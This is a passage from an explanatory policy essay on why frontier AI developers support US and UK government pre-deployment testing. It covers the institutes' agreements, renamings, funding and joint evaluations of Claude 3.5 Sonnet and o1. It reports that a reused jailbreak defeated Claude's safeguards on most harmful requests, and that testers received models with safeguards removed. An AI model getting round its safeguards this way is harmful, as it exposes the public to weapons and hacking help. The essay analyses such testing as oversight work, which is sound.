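# Why frontier AI developers back government pre-deployment testing, and whether they will defend it

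## What government testing is, and what defending it would mean

In pre-deployment testing, an outside body evaluates an AI model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before the public can use the model. In the United States and Britain, that body is a small government institute. The models come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

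The arrangement is voluntary. Since 2023 these companies have promised governments early access to their models, in 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the American institute, and later that year many developers asked Congress to write that institute into law. Because they chose to do this, it is reasonable to ask what they hoped to gain, and whether they would give up money or political favour to keep the institutes running. Their willingness matters because a public body usually needs a constituency, meaning organised groups that benefit from it and would act politically to protect it. The public that testing protects is large and mostly unorganised, so apart from some advocacy groups, the organised parties with the most direct stake are the companies whose models the institutes test.

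Both institutes have changed names, the American one twice:

- November 2023: the US Commerce Department founds the AI Safety Institute (AISI) inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. Britain founds its own AI Safety Institute in the same month.
- February 2025: the British government renames the UK institute the AI Security Institute.
- June 2025: Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, renames the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
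- Autumn 2026: the US institute becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### What a company hands over, and who sees the results

The 2024 agreements were memoranda of understanding, signed statements of intended cooperation that are not legally binding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* (2024), the institute would get access to major new models for testing before and after their public release. It would also work with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI announced agreements with the US institute in May 2026.

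Developers frequently give testers versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026). A commercial chatbot is trained to refuse dangerous requests, and usually has separate filters that block some answers. If it refuses to tell a tester how to culture a pathogen, the tester learns very little about what the model could have explained. Safeguards also fail when users find ways around them, and a thief who copied the model might remove them. Evaluators therefore want to measure the model's capability with the safeguards off, and separately test how hard the safeguards are to beat. Handing over such a model is sensitive for the company, because an unreleased flagship model without safeguards is among its most valuable and potentially most embarrassing assets.

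Testing focuses mainly on cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (2026). The US institute chairs an interagency group, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which also covers nuclear and radiological security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

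One example of this testing is DualChem, a chemistry test from October 2026. Scale AI, a company that builds data sets and tests for AI models, worked on it with the US institute, and FedScoop described it in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Its 600 questions cover subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, and they are deliberately ambiguous. For example, a procedure for synthesizing a protein could lead to a useful material or a harmful one. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which generally got about half the answers right. The best got about 67%. When models flagged a question as potentially dual-use, they usually answered it anyway.

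Those are Scale's own figures, and they are only indirect evidence of uplift, the help a model gives a person beyond what the person already knows. Uplift is what the testers care about most. A model can answer chemistry questions correctly without enabling a novice to make anything, so testers generally have to watch people attempt a task with and without the model. The method is still unsettled, and in November 2026 the US institute asked for public comment on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*.

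The developer sees the results so that it can fix the problems testers find before release. Other parts of the government see them too. Evaluators from across the government may take part in a test, and the 2026 agreements allow testing in classified settings. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the original members of TRAINS in November 2024: the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies had joined.

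The public is in a weaker position, because it learns about the US institute's evaluations only if the institute publishes them. By May 2026 the institute had completed more than 40, some of them on unreleased models. A month later White House officials told it to stop issuing its model assessments, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by the Hindustan Times. It had still not resumed publishing them in November, when the Associated Press reported on the institute in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The institute did continue to publish guidance on methods, such as the uplift draft.

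On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that created another American channel for testing. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the order puts the NSA in charge of classified benchmarks and creates a government-managed review window before release. It encourages early access without requiring it, and disclaims any intent to set up mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). In *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that the White House completed the resulting framework for cyber testing in August and that companies take part by invitation. Officials did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a start date, Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The US institute also has a role in this framework, so the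 two channels overlap, and neither gives officials the authority to hold a model back.

### What a secretary can do alone, and what takes an act of Congress

The Commerce Department set up the US institute after President Biden issued an executive order on AI in 2023, without an act of Congress. The Commerce Secretary has wide discretion over the department's offices, and can use it to rename the institute, change its work, leave its posts empty or merge it into another office. Trump revoked Biden's order in his first week back in office (Investing News Network, *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, 2025). The institute continued because the new Commerce Secretary chose to keep it, with a mission that put more weight on national security and American competitiveness, according to Oduro's *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (2025).

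A government can underfund a testing body as easily as it can rename one. The US institute receives $10 million a year, according to Associated Press figures, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A vacancy at the top, some departures and an instruction to stop publishing can make an office that small largely ineffective without anyone abolishing it. The US institute went through all three in 2026 without a vote in Congress.

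Statutory authorization, or codification, means that Congress establishes a body and its tasks by law, so no president or secretary can abolish it alone. Some lawmakers had drafted bills to codify the US institute, but Congress had passed none as of May 2026.

An order Trump issued in September 2026 shows fairly well what a president can change without Congress. It told the executive branch to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order covers correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. It leaves the definition of artificial intelligence in the United States Code unchanged and uses that definition for "super intelligence". It also directs the president's science adviser to submit proposed legislative language to change the law itself. The US institute has no entry in the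 Code to protect its name, and by October it had become CAISSI.

The institute could still run short of money even if a statute established it, because Congress authorizes and funds agencies in separate decisions. The statute also would not settle whom the director answers to, or whether findings are made public, unless its text addressed those questions. In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three senior institute officials to the White House, according to a report in The Information that CNA relayed in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A statute that only established the institute would probably not have prevented that.

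### What a developer may hope to gain

Companies give public-spirited reasons for accepting tests, and some of them may be sincere. They also have three more self-interested reasons.

One is reputation, and with it legitimacy, meaning that the public, customers and lawmakers accept that a company may properly build and sell what it does. A company that submits to a government test can tell wary customers that someone outside the company has examined the model. When Microsoft signed with the US institute, Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, called rigorous testing "essential to building trust and confidence" (quoted in Fox Business, *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*, 2026). The trade outlet PYMNTS, in *White House AI Tests Could Become a New Trust Signal for Banks* (2026), suggested that banks and other regulated companies could come to treat a government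 check as a seal of inspection. That is a forecast, and the article contains no evidence that any bank has yet chosen a model for that reason.

Government testing might also help protect developers from lawsuits. A developer whose model had helped someone do harm could cite the government's test as evidence that it had taken reasonable care. A legal safe harbor would go further by protecting developers from some liability if they met stated conditions, which could include testing. NIST did not mention any such protection when it announced the agreements. Developers have asked for relief from liability in other ways. According to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*, Google told the administration in March 2025 that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users", but did not tie this request to testing.

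Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. A federal ceiling bars stricter state rules, while a federal floor allows them, and companies that complain about a patchwork of state laws generally want a ceiling. If a federal institute already tests frontier models, a developer can argue that states don't need to regulate the same risks. Google's March 2025 submission asked for preemption of state laws on frontier models and also proposed that the Commerce Department and NIST lead on voluntary evaluations. This doesn't prove that Google saw the two requests as a trade, but it shows that they are easily compatible.

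### Four things to defend

A company that says it supports an institute could mean any of the following:

- Its existence. The institute goes on as a distinct unit with its own staff and tasks.
- Its money. The institute can afford people and computers good enough to test the newest models.
- Its independence. The staff decide what to test and what to conclude, and they publish without needing approval from the White House or from the companies.
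- Its power. The institute can require a developer to submit a model, or can stop a release.

In the summer of 2026 the US institute existed, had its allocation and was still testing models internally, but it could not publish what it found.

Suppose a developer finishes a model in March, plans to sell it from April, and expects $50 million a week in sales. Congress is considering whether to double the US institute's $10 million in funding. Supporting the institute's existence and funding would cost the developer almost nothing, only its share of the taxes. With the extra money, the institute would finish its tests sooner, and a good result would impress customers more.

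Now suppose that Congress also considers giving the institute authority to stop a release, and that the testers find the model can break into corporate networks with little human help. A six-week hold would cost the developer $300 million, or thirty times the institute's present yearly allocation, and more if a rival launched in the meantime. Its executives may lobby against that authority because they sincerely believe that their own safeguards are sufficient and that the testers are too cautious. The testers' independence helps the company by making a favourable report more believable, but the company would rather keep an unfavourable one private.

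The hypothetical works less well for the power to require tests. A rule that bound every developer would slow the company's rivals too, and a company that already submits its models would lose little by it. Anthropic told the administration in March 2025 that developers should have to test their systems if there is evidence that AI poses critical national security risks. That position is consistent with both sincere concern about the risks and the interest of a company that tests anyway, so we can't infer the motive from the statement alone.

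### Four tests of reliability

When conditions are favourable, companies will publicly support government testing whether they value it for its own sake or for the benefits that come with it. The two kinds of company behave differently only when conditions change, and four changes seem most informative.

1. A change of government. Praising an institute that the president likes also pleases the president. Support is worth more if the company repeats it to a successor who distrusts the institute.
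2. The loss of a hoped-for side benefit. A developer might back an institute as part of a bargain over state laws. The bargain could collapse, or Congress could grant preemption with no institute attached, and in either case the developer would have lost that reason to care.
3. An unwelcome finding. The question here is whether a company keeps handing over models after testers report that one of them is dangerous or that its safeguards are weak, especially if they report it publicly. An institute that publishes nothing seldom puts its supporters to this test.
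4. A real cost. This could be a delayed release, money, or the anger of officials who control contracts and permits. Statements and consultation responses cost a large company almost nothing.

A company's silence is hard to interpret under any of these. OpenAI discussed the importance of the US institute with administration officials in 2026, according to people familiar with the matter, and such private lobbying often leaves no public trace. Some companies may also help an institute most by keeping quiet. In April 2026 the White House asked the US institute's new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign within days of his starting, reportedly because of his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Public praise from Anthropic might not have helped the institute that month. A public act that goes against a company's other interests is therefore strong evidence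 of support, while the absence of one is weaker evidence against it.

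## 2023 and 2024: from public promises to signed agreements

### The White House commitments

The first promises came in July 2023, before either institute existed, when seven AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

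The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of the companies' promises. They promised "internal and external red-teaming" of their models, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. They agreed to check whether a model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, control physical systems, copy itself, or help someone build a biological, chemical or radiological weapon, and whether it was biased. Each company would design its own programme and draw on "independent domain experts", so the company would pick its own outside testers. No company promised to let a government test a model, but they did promise to share information about risks with one another and with governments.

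The testing promise was also fairly narrow. It covered only generative models more powerful than those already released, which included GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan. For models in scope, the companies agreed to publish reports that included their safety evaluations, as far as they could responsibly disclose them. They intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

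The signatories also endorsed a partly commercial reason for testing. According to the commitments, red-teaming was essential for "building successful products" and "ensuring public confidence in AI", as well as for national security. The White House published the text and may have drafted that sentence, so it is weak evidence of what any one company thought, though every signatory agreed to it.

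### A legal duty to report

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which led to the US institute. Its compulsory part told the Commerce Secretary to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", which roughly means a general-purpose model that could seriously threaten national security or public health. Biden based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, describes as a Cold War-era law that gives the president powers to ensure the nation's defence.

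The companies had to tell the government:

- what they were training or planned to train, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, and that a thief would need to copy the model), and how they guarded them;
- how the model had performed in red-team tests, and what they had done about the results.

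Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

These reports covered the companies' own tests. The order gave NIST 270 days, until late July 2024, to write guidance on red-teaming. In the meantime, a company had to hand over the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication and a few other subjects. A developer that had asked its model only twenty easy questions about pathogens could comply by reporting the answers. A developer that hadn't tested for a particular danger had nothing to report about it.

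The Biden administration began to apply the requirement at the end of January 2024. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) quoted Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, as saying that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". The companies still had no common standard to test against.

When two developers signed agreements with the US institute that August, companies with models above the threshold already had a legal duty to report, whether they signed or not. By choosing to sign, the two developers also offered government staff a chance to run their own tests, which the reporting rule didn't require. The reporting duty ended when Biden's order was rescinded, which happened on 20 January 2025 according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research arm. The agreements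 continued, and the parties later renegotiated them.

### The memoranda of August 2024

NIST announced the memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that 16 companies had made the White House commitments by then, so 14 of them had not yet signed such a memorandum.

The memoranda provided for access to major new models before and after release, and for joint research on evaluating a model's capabilities and risks and reducing those risks. NIST presented the agreements as building on Biden's order and the 2023 commitments. Access after release is useful because millions of users will find techniques that a few testers missed.

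Neither the institute nor the companies appear to have published the memoranda themselves. Outsiders therefore can't tell:

- how long before a release the institute receives a model;
- which models count as "major", and who decides;
- whether testers get a version without safeguards or only what a customer would see;
- who decides what the institute publishes, and whether the company can object first;
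- how either side ends the arrangement.

The depth of testers' access could matter a great deal, because testers who can't switch off a model's refusals may underestimate what it can do. Anthropic had already let the UK institute test an earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post on that release, inferred that the testers had only the shallowest kind of access, since Anthropic would otherwise have mentioned deeper access. This inference rests on Anthropic's silence and could be wrong.

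Because the memoranda weren't binding, a developer that disliked a finding could release the model anyway and decline to submit its next model. The institute's main leverage was publicity, which would work only if it published its findings.

### The first joint tests

On 19 November 2024, the two institutes published their first joint results, which covered an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released on 22 October. On 18 December they published results for OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) puts "joint" in quotation marks, which seems fair because each institute ran its own tests, though they worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings.

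They tested both models on biology, on hacking, and on software and AI development. They also tested Claude's safeguards. Some tests were simply sets of questions. In others the model had to do a job on a computer:

1. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task and of its tools, such as a command line.
2. The model replied with an action.
3. The software carried out the action in an isolated environment and sent back the result.
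4. The loop continued until the model finished or ran out of steps.

In the American hacking test of o1, each model had ten attempts at every challenge, with up to 100 messages per attempt. The headline figure is the share of challenges that a model solved at least once. Before the full run, staff tried the set-up on separate tasks and fixed problems that might have limited the models' performance.

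The scores below come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. "Best rival" means the highest-scoring older model that the institutes ran for comparison, which sometimes came from the same company as the model being tested.

| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | Best rival | o1 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
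| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving a machine-learning model (100% = best human result) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

An apprentice here is someone with one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity.

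Many of these gaps are too small to mean much. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported a standard error of 8 percentage points for o1's 45%. The British apprentice-level result covered only 13 tasks, so one more success would have raised the score by almost 8 points. Claude scored 36% at that level in November, and 46% a month later as a comparison model for o1. The UK institute may have changed its software or its scoring in between. The clearest difference was in the American hacking test, where o1 solved everything that any other model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that no other model solved.

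The US institute tested biology skills with multiple-choice questions on practical research tasks. Claude without tools did significantly worse than human experts in every category except reading tables. With bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. o1 performed about as well as the best comparison models and also improved with tools. The UK institute ran biology tests too, but withheld its findings both times.

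The least flattering results concerned Claude's safeguards. They worked well against people who simply asked for something harmful. In the American test, 98% of the answers got the lowest possible score for helpfulness. But they worked badly against jailbreaks, inputs written to trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. The UK institute tested the new model with an unchanged jailbreak that it had built for the previous version of Claude. On one set of harmful requests, the new model complied 78% of the time on a single try, and with 98% of the requests at least once in five tries. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) concluded that the safeguards wouldn't reliably stop a determined person, which they said was consistent with earlier research on other companies' systems.

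The institutes shared their initial findings with both developers before release. They didn't report whether either company changed anything in response, and Anthropic released its model with safeguards that the testers could still bypass. The release may not have been reckless, since the testers had found only limited abilities in most of the areas they published results on, but it shows that a finding could do little on its own.

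The institutes were candid about other limits:

- They tested for what they called a "limited period", without giving the number of days.
- They spent far less on each task than a human professional would have cost, so a better-funded user might get more out of the same model.
- They had an early version of o1 that struggled to use tools and format its output. They worked around these problems, but a version with better tool use might have scored higher.
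- That version also lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release, which may be why the institutes published no safeguard test for o1.

Most importantly for the companies' reputations, both technical reports open with a disclaimer that readers should not take the results as an indication that a model is "safe or appropriate for release", or treat comparisons between models as an endorsement of any of them.

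### From a signature to a reputation

For testing to improve a company's reputation, the company has to announce that it has agreed to testing, then mention the tests when it releases a model. The mention has to reach people who don't fully trust the company's own claims, and those people then have to buy, vote or work differently because of it. There is decent evidence for every step except that final change in behavior.

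Both companies welcomed the agreements in statements that Jackson collected in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024). Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, said that the institute would "rigorously test our models before widespread deployment" and that the work would set new benchmarks for trustworthy AI. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that OpenAI strongly supported the institute's mission and that it had a critical role in "defining U.S. leadership". Clark mainly talked about trust in the product, while Kwon put more weight on American leadership, which may appeal more to lawmakers.

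Developers then mentioned the tests in the documents they publish alongside a model to describe its abilities and risks. Anthropic wrote in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* that the two institutes had tested the new Claude before deployment, as part of its "continued effort to partner with external experts". OpenAI used the same phrase in its system card for o1, and wrote that the institutes' evaluations were "not included in this report".

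The order of publication helped the companies. The institutes published their findings on Claude four weeks after Anthropic released it, and those on o1 thirteen days after OpenAI released it. On release day, when press coverage is heaviest, readers could learn that two governments had tested the model but not what they had found.

Journalists sometimes strengthened the claim further. On 7 November 2024, before the institutes had published anything about the new Claude, Campus Technology's *Anthropic Releases Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku* (2024) said that Anthropic had worked with them to "ensure" that the model adhered to ASL-2 safety standards. ASL-2 is a level in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for matching safeguards to a model's abilities. Neither institute certified this in its published findings. Campus Technology covers technology for universities, and some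 of its readers, who choose software for thousands of people, may have come away with a stronger assurance than the testers gave.

Enterprise buyers like these have the most money to spend of any audience, but a careful buyer would learn little from the reports. They cover a narrow set of dangers, mostly weapons, crime and hacking, and leave out what a hospital would probably ask about first, such as how often the model gets a dose wrong.

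Lawmakers are a more plausible audience. Whatever the tests find, a company that already opens its models to federal testers can tell them that voluntary cooperation works and that a mandate would add cost without much safety.

Employees may also care about outside testing. Some researchers join frontier developers because they worry about the technology, and rival companies compete for them. Outside testing gives these researchers some evidence that their employer isn't the only judge of its own models. It is hard to say how much this affects whether they stay, and neither company mentioned it when signing.

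### Did the reputation pay?

Google, Microsoft and xAI announced agreements with the US institute only in May 2026, about twenty months after OpenAI and Anthropic, and Meta wasn't part of that group. If customers valued government testing, companies without agreements should have suffered for it, but there is no obvious public evidence that any of these four lost customers because it hadn't signed. Google and Microsoft sell to many cautious corporate buyers, and both would have had good reason to sign much sooner if those buyers had been asking for a government test.

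This comparison has weaknesses. Google and Microsoft had long-established reputations, so they may have needed the help less than two young companies did. All four may have shared models with officials privately. Joining the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group that supported the institute's work, was also an easier way to be seen with the institute. Jackson lists Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia as members, along with OpenAI. A casual observer might not have noticed the difference between joining the consortium and handing over an unreleased model. The benefit could therefore have been real but small, or it could have gone to almost every company.

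Testing can also damage a company's reputation. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, published by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, cites the Claude results as evidence of "significant shortcomings" in both biology and safeguards. It uses the findings to argue that the US institute's work was important, which helped the institute more than it helped Anthropic. A company that cared only about publicity would see that as a risk.

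The Claude report probably did limited damage, however, because the institutes noted that other companies' systems had similar weaknesses and tested no other company's safeguards in the same exercise. It was therefore only a mild test of a company's support for government testing. A harder test would be a report, published shortly before launch, that one company's model was clearly more dangerous than its rivals' models.

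Reputation is therefore a plausible reason for signing, but probably not a sufficient one. The companies could expect some goodwill from the announcement itself while giving up very little, but the institutes explicitly refused to give them a certificate.

### Other reasons to sign

Some people at these companies may simply think that governments should test powerful models. The evidence of this is better for Anthropic than for OpenAI. According to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*, Anthropic publicly called in 2023 for $15 million in additional funding for NIST, a government laboratory. This was before California's lawmakers introduced the bill that later worried the industry. Anthropic also let the UK institute test Claude before it had any agreement with the American one.

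OpenAI may have been just as sincere, but its earlier actions are weaker evidence of it. It had made the White House commitments and joined the consortium, but so had Meta, Google and Microsoft, which didn't sign agreements in 2024.

Governments have expertise in weapons and cyberattacks that private companies can't easily hire, partly because much of it is classified. In the test of o1, OpenAI got advice from government experts without having to employ them. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the hacking evaluations. They read records of the model's attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were and where the model was strong or weak. Specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

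The published tests make this look less valuable than it might have been. The US institute used public test sets for its main measurements, which either company could have run itself. The UK institute contributed more new material, including 32 private hacking tasks and a private collection of criminal requests that it developed in consultation with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. It also had the biology findings that it chose not to publish, which may have been the most useful part of the exercise for the developers if they saw them.

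Accepting this help also exposes companies to scrutiny. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which examined the voluntary testing that Trump set up in 2026, listed closer security collaboration as a possible benefit for companies and "more probing questions" about architecture, training data and red-team results as a possible burden. The same trade-off probably existed in 2024. The burden would be greater for a company that had something to hide or expected officials to leak.

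**Influence over standards.** Kwon also said that OpenAI looked forward to working with the institute "to inform safety best practices and standards for AI models". Biden's order required NIST to write the guidance companies would follow when reporting their test results. A developer that worked with NIST's evaluators every week could tell them which tests were impractical, and might get rules that suited its own methods. This motive is self-interested, but the evaluators would benefit too, because nobody else understood these models as well as their developers did.

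NIST announced the memoranda in the same week that California legislators voted on SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models that would have imposed penalties on developers. Bloomberg Government's first report on the agreements, *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024), mentioned the bill, as did Varghese's *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing*. According to Jackson, the state Assembly passed the bill on Wednesday 28 August and the Senate approved it on Thursday, the day of NIST's announcement.

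OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that, "for many reasons", it was important for testing to happen "at the national level". Jackson read this as a dig at the bill, and it is hard to read it any other way, because OpenAI had written to California lawmakers with its concerns. A memorandum carried no penalties, and it gave opponents of state regulation a federal alternative to cite.

The timing is weak evidence of why these two companies signed, though. Agreements like these presumably take weeks or months to negotiate, so the announcement date reveals little about when the companies decided. The announcement also came too late to affect the Assembly, and could mostly have been useful with Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed the bill a month later. Wanting a federal alternative to SB 1047 also doesn't explain which companies signed. Google and Meta had written to lawmakers with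 concerns about the bill too, and had as much reason as OpenAI to want an alternative, but neither signed a memorandum that summer. Anthropic, which did sign, had spent part of the summer pushing for amendments to the bill.

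## July to December 2024: the campaign to put the US institute into law

In July 2024 the US institute was eight months old, and the election was little more than three months away. The institute was created under an executive order that the next president could revoke. Technology companies, universities and advocacy groups sent Congress two joint letters, on 29 July and 21 October, asking it to authorize the institute by statute. Committees in both chambers approved bills to do this, but neither bill got a vote in the full Senate or House.

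### Who signed

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit advocacy group, led both letters. The July letter went to the senior Democrat and Republican on each of the two committees with authority over NIST: Maria Cantwell and Ted Cruz on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Zoe Lofgren and Frank Lucas on the House Science Committee. The groups sent it a few days before the Senate committee was due to consider a bill on the institute, according to *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress* (Gastfriend, 2024). The October letter went to the leaders of both parties in each chamber, with 66 signatories, up from 49.

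| | 29 July | 21 October |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon | signed | signed |
| Anthropic, Google | did not sign | signed |
| xAI | did not sign | did not sign |
| Chip makers | none | AMD, GlobalFoundries, Intel, Micron, Samsung's American arm |
| Defence suppliers | Palantir | Palantir, Lockheed Martin, General Dynamics Information Technology |
| Retailers | National Retail Federation | National Retail Federation |
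| AI safety groups (examples) | Center for AI Policy, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Policy, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice |

We shouldn't read much into Anthropic's and Google's absence in July. Anthropic had asked for more money for NIST the year before. *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), a page the House Science Committee posted in September, lists both companies and OpenAI as endorsers of the House bill. xAI isn't on that list either. Nvidia, which had joined the institute's consortium, signed neither letter.

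The other signatories had their own reasons to want the institute. Retailers buy AI systems that they can't easily test, and chip makers sell more chips if retailers buy more AI. The safety groups wanted a government body that understood dangerous models, and some of them probably hoped it would get stronger powers later. Any text that the Center for AI Policy, Meta and Palantir would all sign had to leave out whatever one of them would refuse, so the letters show the minimum that the companies supported. Some of them may privately have wanted more.

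### What they argued

The July signatories began by arguing that a statute would ensure that companies of all sizes "continue to have a voice" in developing standards and guidelines. They added that there was "no one better than American innovators" to say which guidelines would be necessary and practical, and that companies could more easily adopt standards "without being overly burdened" if they had helped to write them.

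The case for this is good, since the developers know things about their models that no outside expert knows. But a company that wanted weak standards would say roughly the same thing. Some Republicans were already suspicious. The day before the Senate committee met, Axios (2024) quoted a senior Senate Republican aide who saw evidence of "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the officials meant to oversee it. The aide pointed to the Biden administration's hiring of people from the technology industry, which is weaker evidence of this than the letter itself.

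The signatories then argued that the institute would help businesses adopt AI faster. They cited a December 2023 survey of small businesses, in which 52% named issues like data privacy as a barrier to adopting AI and 50% named uncertainty over regulation. They said guidelines from a trusted public body would "de-risk" the technology, so more companies would use it. Their precedent was NIST's voluntary privacy framework, which one company had called a "market differentiator".

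This argument has two weaknesses. The evidence for the privacy framework consisted of testimonials from companies that used it, which don't show whether the framework increased adoption. And half of the surveyed businesses worried about regulation, which an institute without regulatory power can't settle. Guidelines could help indirectly if lawmakers accepted them as a substitute for rules, but the signatories did not argue this.

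The adoption argument also fits the institute's guidance work much better than its tests of frontier models. A shop that wants to know whether a chatbot will invent a refund policy learns nothing from a test of whether the underlying model can help with a cyberattack. The July signatories wrote about consortium members, benchmarks and guidelines. They listed red-teaming and capability evaluations among the topics the guidelines would cover, but did not mention testing models before release.

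The signatories of the October letter asked Congress to codify, and provide resources for, an institute focused on research and on "pre-deployment testing and evaluation of the resilience and safety of AI systems". Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, singled out the same function in *Letter in Support of AI Safety Institute Authorization*. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed their memoranda with the institute before the October letter, so the letter described work that the institute had already agreed to do.

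By October, competition with other countries had become the main argument. Other governments were setting up safety institutes, and the signatories warned that the United States could end up "letting other countries write the rules". The American institute already existed and was working with the British one, so a statute wasn't strictly necessary for this, but it would have added certainty. Foreign partners may hesitate to build common methods with an office that could disappear after an election. The signatories made a similar point when they asked for "much needed certainty" about NIST's role.

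The leadership argument may have been the best for persuading Republicans, but it carried a risk with Cruz. At the Senate committee's meeting, he offered amendments to rein in federal oversight of AI development, which he said could impair innovation, according to Nextgov's *Party line differences emerge over AI oversight, international partnerships* (2024). He also wanted more control over international technology agreements on AI, so he distrusted cooperation with foreign institutes too.

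### A merit of having no power

The July signatories argued that the institute should be at NIST partly because NIST "does not possess regulatory authority" and has a long record of working successfully with the private sector. The Federation of American Scientists (2024), a policy research group that signed in July, repeated the passage when it announced its support.

One can defend this on practical grounds. Companies hand over sensitive information more readily to an agency that can't punish them, and NIST depends on their cooperation because it can't demand anything. Similarly, pilots report their own mistakes to NASA instead of the regulator that licenses them. But that regulator can ground an aircraft. In 2024 the United States had no regulator with similar power over frontier models, and the letters didn't ask for one.

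A company might defend the institute's existence, money, independence or power. The July letter asked Congress only to secure its existence. The October letter also asked for "the accompanying necessary resources", without naming a sum. Neither letter asked Congress to protect the institute's findings from interference by the Commerce Department or the White House. The July letter presented the institute's lack of power as an advantage, and the October letter did not mention it. These requests would have placed little burden on developers.

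### The Senate bill

Cantwell and the Republican senator Todd Young introduced the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, S. 4178, in April 2024, with seven other senators from both parties. Their committee approved a rewritten version in July. The official print, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), contains both the original and the rewritten text.

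The April text gave the institute a director who would report directly to the head of NIST. Among other functions, the institute would work with partners to "perform regular benchmarking and capability evaluations", including red-teaming, and would evaluate general-purpose foundation models. The July version removed the clause creating a director and gave the institute the mission of helping companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. The institute would "support" red-teaming and assess systems using information that was public or that companies had volunteered.

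Cantwell and Young sponsored the rewrite themselves. They may have been trying to win over Republicans, since Cantwell and Cruz were negotiating over the bills at the time, but the reason isn't clear from the text.

The new version put most of the model testing in a separate programme:

1. Within a year, NIST and the Energy Department would set up a testbed programme, a set of facilities for rigorous and repeatable tests, in coordination with the National Science Foundation.
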